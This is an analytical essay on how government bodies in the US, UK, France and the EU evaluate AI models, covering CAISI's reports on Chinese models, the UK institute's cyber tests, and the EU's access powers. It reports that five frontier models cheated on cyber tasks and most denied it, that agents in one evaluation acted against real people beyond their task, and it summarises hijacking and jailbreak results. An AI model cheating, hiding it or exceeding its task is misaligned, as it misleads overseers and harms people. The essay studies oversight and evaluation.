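The centre still tests for dangers such as help with cyberattacks and chemical weapons, but its mandate is now much more about competition between countries. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists duties that include evaluating "U.S. and adversary" systems, tracking the adoption of foreign AI, and looking for backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' models. The centre must also protect American technology from burdensome regulation abroad and help ensure American dominance of international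 standards. The second S in its name dates from autumn 2026 and stands for "super", because President Trump wants people to say "super intelligence" instead of AI (Hendrix, 2026, *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*).

These duties give CAISI an interest in American models doing well. France's culture ministry would also like its national developer to succeed, but CAISI has a written instruction to promote American industry. Under Trump's AI Action Plan, it also had to publish evaluations of advanced Chinese models, so it didn't choose the subject of its best-known report.

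### What CAISI compared

CAISI tested three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) against OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI used 19 benchmarks, 13 of which measured performance. Some of the 19 were public, and others were private benchmarks that CAISI had built with universities and other agencies.

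CAISI reprinted many of the scores that December in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, which covers a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI. These are the percentages of tasks that DeepSeek's best model and three of the American ones solved:

| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | Cybersecurity | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 |
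| Cybench | Cybersecurity | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 |
| MMMLU | Knowledge in many languages | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.2 |
| GPQA | Advanced science | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 |

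GPT-5 beat V3.1 on all eight benchmarks, so CAISI was right that the best American model led on almost every one. GPT-5's lead ranged from less than one percentage point on MMLU-Pro to more than 33 on Cybench.

The choice of comparison model matters just as much. V3.1 beat Opus 4 on the science test and both mathematics tests. It also beat gpt-oss on six of the eight benchmarks, losing only on cybersecurity. Gpt-oss was the only American open-weight model in the comparison, and all of DeepSeek's models are open-weight. Someone choosing an open-weight model for ordinary work could therefore have read the same table as a recommendation for DeepSeek.

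### The cost comparison

NIST announced that DeepSeek models "cost more to use than comparable U.S. models", but the underlying finding was that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's V3.1 for similar performance across the 13 benchmarks. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies the American model as GPT-5-mini. CAISI matched the two on performance rather than size, which is sensible because buyers pay for results. But one cheaper OpenAI model doesn't show that American models in general were cheaper.

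The finding also went out of date quickly. An article on CryptoRank criticizes CAISI for leaving out newer DeepSeek models whose prices had fallen by more than half. It apparently refers to V3.2-Exp, which DeepSeek released only the day before the report, so CAISI could hardly have tested it. The price cut was still large enough to reverse the result. GPT-5-mini cost 65 cents for every dollar that V3.1 cost, while a DeepSeek model at half V3.1's price would cost 50 cents if it used the same number of tokens.

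CAISI reached a different conclusion the next time it compared costs. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) found that V4 was cheaper than the most competitive American model, GPT-5.4 mini, on five of seven benchmarks. V4 ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. CAISI compared the cost of tasks that both models solved, because a model with a low price per token can still cost more if it uses many more tokens. V4's output cost $3.48 per million tokens and GPT-5.4 mini's cost $4.50, so V4 would lose its advantage on output if it needed about 30% more tokens.

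By November 2026, Congress was treating cheap Chinese models as a problem for American industry. In a joint report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) lists low cost among the reasons for their spread and finds that the United States lacks a competitive open-weight alternative.

### The security gap

The largest differences in the DeepSeek report concerned security. CAISI tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads while working for a user. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, followed such instructions 12 times as often as the leading American models did. CAISI also tested jailbreaking, or wording a request so that a model ignores its safeguards. With one common technique, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

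The gap of 94 to 8 would remain under any reasonable choice of statistics, and CAISI had picked the DeepSeek model that did best. Eight months earlier, private researchers had also found DeepSeek easy to trick into giving dangerous instructions (Meyer, 2025, *China's DeepSeek AI is full of misinformation*).

It is less clear how much of such a gap comes from the model itself. A company that runs its own closed model can add filters around it, while someone who downloads an open-weight model gets it without them. In NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), on a model from the Beijing company Z.ai, CAISI explains that it tested the security of American models with their makers' outer safeguards on. It tested the security of the Chinese models without any added safeguards, as a person hosting them would run them. For the capability tests, CAISI used American models with the outer safeguards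 off, so that refusals wouldn't hide what the models could do.

Each setting suits the test it was used for. But anyone who combines the two sets of results will picture an American model that is as capable as the version without safeguards and as safe as the version with them, which the public can't buy. CAISI discloses this in an appendix. A fairer test of the developers' training would compare open-weight models with one another, or apply the same filter to every model.

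GLM-5.2 also shows that Chinese models need not have weak security. It resisted all 31 public hijacking attacks that CAISI tried, and it withstood attacks tailored to each model for longer than the other open-weight models did, though not as long as the closed American ones. It refused most openly malicious cyber requests but none of the more technical attack tasks, and it answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did. Anyone who hosts an open-weight model can remove its refusals, so the refusal results show only how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2 through prompts.

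### Political answers

CAISI also tested whether the models repeated misleading claims favoured by the Chinese Communist Party, and reported that DeepSeek's models did so four times as often as the American ones. The test had 190 questions, according to iHLS's *Study Flags Security Gaps and CCP Alignment in Chinese DeepSeek AI Models*. Ticong's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (2025) gives rates of 5% in English and 12% in Chinese for DeepSeek, and 2 to 3% for the American models. The fourfold difference therefore fits the Chinese answers better than the English ones, and even in Chinese, DeepSeek usually didn't repeat the claims.

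The bias is still real, and Ticong reports that it was in the model's weights, so people who run DeepSeek on their own computers get it too. In December CAISI found the same pattern in Kimi K2 Thinking, whose answers agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI had enlarged the set of questions by then, so these figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones.

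CAISI's mandate covers foreign influence, so it designed the test to cover the Chinese government's claims and not the US government's. The result is useful to someone worried about Chinese propaganda, but it can't show that American models are politically neutral. CAISI's longer 2026 reports, on V4 and GLM-5.2, have no section on political content.

### What Lutnick added

In the press release, Lutnick said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind," and that this weakness showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted." According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags*, the report itself included a disclaimer that it did not endorse any product or claim that one was superior, and it acknowledged limits in its methods.

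"Trailing far behind" fairly describes DeepSeek's cybersecurity scores but not its general knowledge scores. Lutnick's warning about foreign AI goes much further than the measurements. CAISI had tested only one Chinese company's models, but the warning would apply equally to Mistral's, which CAISI hadn't examined.

The loudest critic was Hartford, who develops open models. *The Demonization of DeepSeek* called the evaluation a "political hit piece disguised as science" and objected that there was no evidence of backdoors or spyware. But the release didn't claim that CAISI had found any, so this objection doesn't challenge the results on hijacking or jailbreaking. It is a better response to Lutnick's talk of danger, which might well have led people to assume that DeepSeek's models were spying on them.

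CAISI could have done more to protect its findings. The release's own summary is just as sweeping. It says DeepSeek lags in "performance, cost, security and adoption", then reports that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January. Low adoption isn't a defect in a model in any case, and listing it beside weak security makes the report look like a tally of American victories.

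### How the methods improved

CAISI's later reports are more careful and contain no triumphant quotations from ministers. The V4 evaluation, published on 1 May 2026, combines the results of 16 benchmarks into one score per model with a formula that closely resembles the one arenas use:

P(model i solves task j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ_i − δ_j)))

Here θ is the model's ability and δ is the difficulty of the task, which replaces the second model. On CAISI's scale, V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. On a task that V4 would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would be expected to succeed about 93% of the time.

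DeepSeek's own tests had put V4 level with American models that were about two months old, while CAISI's put it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The disagreement comes mostly from the choice of tests. GPT-5.5 led V4 by 39 percentage points on a set of hacking puzzles and by 33 on a test of abstract reasoning, but by only two points on average across three mathematics tests. If the five subject areas count equally, as in CAISI's method, the hacking and abstract reasoning tests account for 72% of the gap in raw scores.

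CAISI's selection may still be sound. Both models solved nearly all the mathematics problems, so those tests couldn't separate them. CAISI had also committed to its set of benchmarks before it saw the results, as Brundage and colleagues recommend for auditors. It therefore couldn't drop tests afterwards because DeepSeek had done well on them, though a tester can still favour one side when choosing the benchmarks. CAISI built PortBench, a programming test on which V4 did much worse than GPT-5.5, and hasn't made it public, so outsiders can't check whether its tasks are fair.

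The GLM-5.2 report does more to treat a foreign developer fairly. It lists Z.ai's claims beside CAISI's findings and shows margins of error. CAISI ran the model on its own servers with Z.ai's recommended settings. For the mathematics tests, it used a special prompt from the company, without which scores were 5 to 10% lower. It served a compressed version of the model because Z.ai seemed to do the same for its customers, and it checked that it could reproduce the company's results on two benchmarks. The operators of compar:IA have struggled with the same problems of prompts and compression. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and about as capable as an OpenAI model from six months earlier.

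In July 2026, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute jointly published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). Moonshot's new model scored 32.2% on a test of cyberattack skills, while the best American models averaged 76.2%. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) points out that CAISI didn't name those American models. The GLM-5.2 report, published two weeks earlier, had named the top scorer on the same benchmark, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which scored 57.2%. Readers therefore can't tell which models achieved the higher scores or whether the public could use them. The two institutes also acknowledged that Kimi K3's overall cyber rating rested on that one benchmark of 41 tasks.

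### Who else found the same

Testers outside the American government have reached similar conclusions about the newest Chinese models. Britain's AI Security Institute ran cyber tests on GLM-5.2 and found it similar to Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on short tasks, as CAISI had. On longer tasks it resembled an older Anthropic model, which put it four to seven months behind the leaders. The British government has less reason than the American one to favor Anthropic, so this result is good support for CAISI's findings. It isn't completely independent, because the two institutes work together and CAISI runs many of its tests on the British institute's software, so the same technical error could affect both.

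CAISI published its assessment of Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, on 17 September. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic, report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that CAISI called it the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks. They also found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100% of simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against Claude. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so these findings are weaker evidence than the British tests.

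The security research firm Irregular also found GLM-5.3 the strongest open model it had tested. The model completed three of 13 simulated attacks at least once but still trailed the leading models, as AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports. In an evaluation published on 30 October, Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at writing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

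These results support CAISI's measurements of cyber skills and the claim that Chinese models trail the best American ones in that field. They don't cover the 2025 cost comparison or the score for political answers, which depend much more on what CAISI decided to count.

### American models get private tests

CAISI's mandate covers both American and foreign systems, but judging by NIST's list of publications, it has published standalone evaluations only of Chinese models since it was renamed in 2025. It uses American models in those reports as the standard for comparison.

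CAISI also tests American models, but in private. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to examine models before release, adding to its earlier partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to CIO Dive, the terms now include directives from the Commerce Secretary and the AI Action Plan. Some of this confidentiality is justified, because unreleased models involve trade secrets and the findings may help attackers. But it means that CAISI can tell American companies about their models' weaknesses privately, while it publishes those of Chinese models on a government website.

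CAISI could publish equivalent reports on American models after their release, and this would take little extra work. It had already run GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview through nine capability benchmarks for comparison with GLM-5.2. It could write up those results in the same format, with the companies' own claims beside them. If the American reports were as blunt as the Chinese ones, they would be far better evidence of impartiality than a disclaimer.

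CAISI has moved closer to the politicians. In June 2026 a letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) cited a Wall Street Journal article about the White House reining in CAISI. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported that in October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. An unnamed official said that coordination with the Commerce Department had been poor. That may be true, but officials who report to the president's advisers are in a weak position to publish something embarrassing about an American company.

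### What this means for arenas

A state arena has some advantages over CAISI's tests. compar:IA ranks French and foreign models in a single table under one method, so its operators can't publish Mistral's high rankings without also publishing its low ones. compar:IA also publishes its votes, whereas outsiders can't rerun CAISI's private tests.

But politicians can misuse an arena's results too, and more easily. Lutnick had to exaggerate the findings of a report that covered 19 benchmarks and included a section on its limits. A French minister who wanted to announce that Mistral had beaten Google would only need to quote the top three entries on the leaderboard. The operators could make this harder by publishing each ranking on a fixed date, with its margins of error in the headline, and having ministers comment separately afterwards.

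## British, French and European official testing bodies

Official testers can set tasks that no visitor to a website would think of, let a model work on them for hours and sometimes examine it before its release. Britain's AI Security Institute, CAISI's partner in testing Kimi K3, has probably done the most of this in Europe. But it needs developers' cooperation to test a model early, whereas compar:IA buys access to models that are already on sale.

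### A research institute inside a ministry

The AI Security Institute is a research organisation within Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It tests leading models before release, tells British and allied governments what it finds, and funds outside research on making AI safer. DSIT gave it £66 million for 2025–26. It has over a hundred technical experts, according to *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech by the AI minister (Narayan, 2026).

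The AI Security Institute's place in government may have changed since then. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) announced a reorganisation in July, and by October the government was publishing Narayan's speech under the Cabinet Office and a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The institute's home page still called it a directorate of DSIT. Its staff answer to ministers either way, but if the new department has absorbed DSIT, they now work in a ministry that also promotes business and trade.

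The institute doesn't license models or approve them for sale. When the government set up the institute in 2023, it said the tests were not meant for declaring any system safe.

### Testing Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 the institute published results for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic considered too powerful for general release. Anthropic had given the institute early access, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment*. The institute has run cyber tests since 2023, so it could compare the model with earlier ones.

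The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. One is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden "flag". No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025. Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time.

Each of those challenges tests one skill, but a real attack combines many. The institute therefore built The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full control. It estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

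Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. Three successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%. This matters less for a security test than for a ranking, because a single complete run shows that the model can carry out the attack.

An arena couldn't have produced this result, partly because it took so much work. The institute allowed 100 million tokens per attempt, so ten attempts could use a billion. At an average of 1,000 tokens each, all the answers compar:IA's models had given by February 2026 would have used only slightly more.

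The institute notes that the simulated network had no active defenders or defensive software, and that the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore couldn't say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. The model failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which focuses on the technology that runs industrial equipment. But it got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial systems.

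These findings were soon out of date. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that in May a newer version finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six on The Last Ones could easily be luck, but the first success on Cooling Tower is harder to attribute to chance.

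According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, the institute also shortened its estimate of how long AI models' cyber skills take to double, from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months by February 2026. This raises the implied yearly increase from about 2.8-fold to nearly sixfold. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend.

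Some sceptics argued that Anthropic was exaggerating. They pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). That would make Mythos Preview less exceptional, but it doesn't weaken the institute's finding about what the model could do.

### Cheating, persuasion and an accident

The institute also studies behaviour that arena voters can't see. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute tested five frontier models on cyber tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked. A visitor to compar:IA sees only the finished answer, so a model that took a forbidden shortcut looks as good as one that did the work.

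The institute has also run large experiments on how chatbots persuade people and published the results in *Science*. In an arena, a model that convinces a visitor of something false may win that visitor's vote.

Testing AI models for dangerous abilities can itself be dangerous. In August 2026 the institute reported that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people, well beyond their task. The institute had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute then paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designs them. By 1 October it was ready to resume most of its evaluations.

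To its credit, the institute disclosed the accident itself. But it also decided when its tests were safe enough to restart, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, another part of the government. Since the institute wants outsiders to check AI developers, it could reasonably accept an outside check on its own laboratory.

### Access depends on permission

British developers and their American competitors voluntarily let the institute test unreleased models. In his speech, Narayan compared the institute to the factory inspectorate of 1833, which began with four inspectors for thousands of mills. He argued that laws achieve little unless the state has people who can enforce them. However, the institute's hundred experts have no right to enter an AI company without its consent, as the 1833 inspectors could with a mill.

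The weakness of this arrangement became obvious on 22 September 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share the models with the institute until American authorities had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model. Neither company had confirmed the report when Kelly's article appeared, but Anthropic had failed to submit a model for the second time in a month.

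The institute thus depends on the American government as well as on American companies. It can buy access once a model is on sale, as compar:IA does, but that is too late for a warning before release. It may also have to test the model with its outer safeguards switched on, which can hide the model's capabilities.

The practical loss may have been smaller than it looked. The institute had paused its highest-risk cyber tests until the week after the releases, so it probably couldn't have run them on the new models in time anyway.

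British ministers have begun to discuss stronger checks. *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduces the Prime Minister's evidence to a parliamentary committee on 30 November. Burnham proposed that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks, possibly from inside the laboratories. Inspectors based there could see models long before release, though they might grow too close to the people they inspect.

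For now this is one of four principles for Britain's 2027 G20 presidency, and Burnham called them the start of a conversation. Breese (2026) had reported in October, in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, that the government was struggling to agree how far its rules should go and which risks they should cover.

### Who decides what the public learns

In a letter dated 29 November, the AI Security Institute (2026) warned Burnham that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, but stressed how uncertain this was. Burnham also quoted the letter, a rare public example of what the institute tells ministers, in his evidence to the committee and published it the same day.

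A government that only wanted to reassure investors would have kept that letter private, but the warning also suited Burnham, who used it to introduce his principles. If he published a report that embarrassed his own government, that would be better evidence of the institute's freedom, but outsiders can't count the reports ministers withhold.

Developers can also influence what is published. At the same hearing, Liam Byrne, the MP who published the transcript, said that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. He didn't name the evaluator, so this isn't evidence about the institute. Some redactions are sensible, since a detailed account of a cyberattack could help criminals. The institute's report on Mythos Preview gives scores and general descriptions but no instructions, which seems a fair compromise.

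### Donations, careers and investment

The institute's core budget is publicly funded, but it accepts money from companies for some of its research. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* reports that OpenAI pledged £5.6 million to the institute's Alignment Project, which supports research on making AI act as intended. Support from Microsoft and others brought the total to over £27 million.

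OpenAI's pledge equals about 8% of the institute's 2025–26 budget, a little below the 10 to 15% limit that accountants use for income from a single client. The conflict of interest is milder because the money is for research rather than tests of OpenAI's models, and it would be milder still if the donation went to a separate body. The institute also has a research agreement with Google DeepMind, another company whose models it has reason to test.

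Most people who can do this work have worked for a developer. Jade Leung, who worked on governance at OpenAI, is now the institute's vice-chair. Geoffrey Irving, recruited to lead the institute's research, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They probably know better than most civil servants where a company might hide a problem. But staff may also hope to work for these companies one day, which could make them reluctant to offend.

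The cooling-off period that Brundage and colleagues recommend would reduce this risk but also shrink the small pool of people Britain can hire from. South Korea's conflict-of-interest rules apparently had this effect, keeping some of the best-informed experts off its panel. It might be more practical to let former developers join at once but bar them from testing their old employer's models for a year or two.

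The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung would also be security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce. The second role gives the institute's findings a direct route to policymakers, but it also means one of the institute's leaders helps shape policies to which those findings are relevant.

The ministers who oversee the UK's AI Security Institute also want AI companies to invest in Britain. DSIT's annual report for 2025–26 lists the institute alongside the first AI Growth Zones and the Sovereign AI Unit, which has backing of up to £500 million. The unit's funding is more than seven times the institute's annual budget, though it may cover several years. A minister about to announce a new data centre might well want to delay a harsh report on the company behind it by a month. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor,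 2026) describes the institute as treading a delicate path as calls for regulation grow.

### INESIA and its link to compar:IA

France's national institute for AI evaluation and security, INESIA, brings together organisations that already existed. LNE (2025), one of its members, gives its official launch date as 31 January 2025 and lists four members:

- ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency
- Inria, the national research institute for computer science
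- LNE, the national measurement and testing laboratory
- PEReN, the digital regulation unit that helped develop compar:IA's scoring method

The Cour des comptes, France's Court of Auditors, names the same four members of INESIA, including PEReN, in *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025). PEReN also contributes to the ranking of the compar:IA arena. That doesn't make the ranking an INESIA evaluation, because DINUM and the culture ministry run the arena and neither belongs to INESIA.

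INESIA has no legal identity of its own. The general secretariat for defence and national security steers it together with the economy ministry's directorate for business (DGE). Britain combines security and industrial policy in much the same way. The economy ministry also helped pay for the trial of Mistral's models in government, so INESIA would need clear rules before it tested a Mistral model.

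LNE brings experience from more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems over 15 years. The Cour des comptes found that the government had planned €36 million for model evaluation and security, including INESIA's creation, but by 30 June 2025 had committed none of the money and hadn't yet chosen an organisation to manage it. INESIA was then far behind its British counterpart, though it has presumably made progress since.

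### EvalAP and the missing plan

French administrations have another tool, EvalAP, for testing models they might use themselves. code.gouv.fr's *evalap* describes it as an openly licensed platform and programming interface for evaluating models. Etalab, DINUM's open-data department, hosts it in its code account.

An office that wants a model to summarise letters from the public could test several on the kind of letters it receives and measure how often each leaves out something important. It can't get this information from compar:IA's visitors, and it doesn't need a specialist in cyberattacks to get it. The choice of model matters because public services share these models. According to the Cour des comptes, DINUM's Albert API, which gives administrations access to open-source models, supports more than 200 public digital products.

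DINUM is involved in a public ranking (compar:IA), an internal testing platform (EvalAP) and the government's trial of Mistral's models. A good EvalAP score would be a much better reason to buy a model than a high place on compar:IA, but only if the tests resembled the office's work and the people choosing the supplier couldn't change the tests afterwards.

France seems to have no public plan for how compar:IA, EvalAP and INESIA should fit together. The Cour des comptes discusses INESIA under trustworthy AI and compar:IA among DINUM's projects for the administration. It also mentions another leaderboard, developed under Inria's leadership, to compare how well models suit French language and culture.

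In April 2026 the French Prime Minister announced a national authority for digital affairs and AI, according to the record of a hearing at the Assemblée nationale. The new authority might eventually divide up this work. Until then, PEReN is the obvious link between compar:IA and INESIA, because it already knows how compar:IA calculates its scores, and its partners in INESIA could check whether the highest-ranked answers are accurate.

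### The European Commission's legal powers

Unlike the British institute, the European Commission has a legal right to demand access to models. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act allows the Commission's AI Office to evaluate a general-purpose model when the developer's documents don't give enough information to judge whether it complies with the law. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, meaning dangers from the most capable models that could affect the whole Union. A scientific panel of independent experts can trigger such an investigation by sending the office a formal alert.

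The Commission can require a developer to provide access to the model for testing through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. It can also appoint independent experts, from the panel or elsewhere, to carry out the evaluation. The Act requires panel members to be independent of AI developers. A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

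Under the Act's timetable, these powers took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the main duties for developers of general-purpose models. There is no clear public sign that the Commission has used them to evaluate a model yet. They have been in force for only four months, and the Act doesn't require the Commission to announce when it starts an evaluation.

A right to test is of little use without staff and equipment. The Cour des comptes reported in November 2025 that France was coordinating TestAI, the only project preparing the EU's planned testing facilities. The Commission can hire outside experts in the meantime, but many of the best qualified have worked for AI developers, as in Britain.

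The Commission also has an industrial policy to protect. Its InvestAI initiative aims to mobilise €200 billion for AI in Europe, including a €20 billion fund for very large computing centres. A damaging report on Mistral would hurt a company this policy is supposed to help, while a damaging report on OpenAI might look like protectionism. The Commission could answer suspicions of favouritism by publishing the experts' methods and findings in full, apart from dangerous details and genuine trade secrets.

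### Why unreleased models matter

The Commission's powers are weakest before a model goes on sale. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Some internal uses may still be covered, for example if a product sold to the public depends on the model. But a company can probably do a lot with a new model before the AI Office has a clear right to test it.

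Developers hold stronger models than those they sell. For example, in April 2026 Mythos Preview could take over a simulated company network, while ordinary customers could use only weaker models. The French public could not have learned from compar:IA's leaderboard that such a model existed.

An unreleased model can cause harm if someone steals it, an employee misuses it, or it acts in ways its developer didn't intend. The institute's letter to Burnham adds that AI companies now use AI to build their next models, and that this seems to be speeding up development. A flaw in a model used only inside a company might therefore affect later models before any outsider has looked for it.

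Early testing also gives defenders time to prepare. In the institute's cyber tests, leading open-weight models now trail closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. If that pattern holds, an ability that testers find in a closed model today could appear in a model anyone can download within a year. A bank or hospital could use that time to fix its weakest systems.

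A public arena can test only the models that developers offer it, either by selling them or, on LMArena, by entering them before release. Earlier access to every model would not help, because a company that considers a model too dangerous to sell can hardly let anonymous visitors try it on a website.
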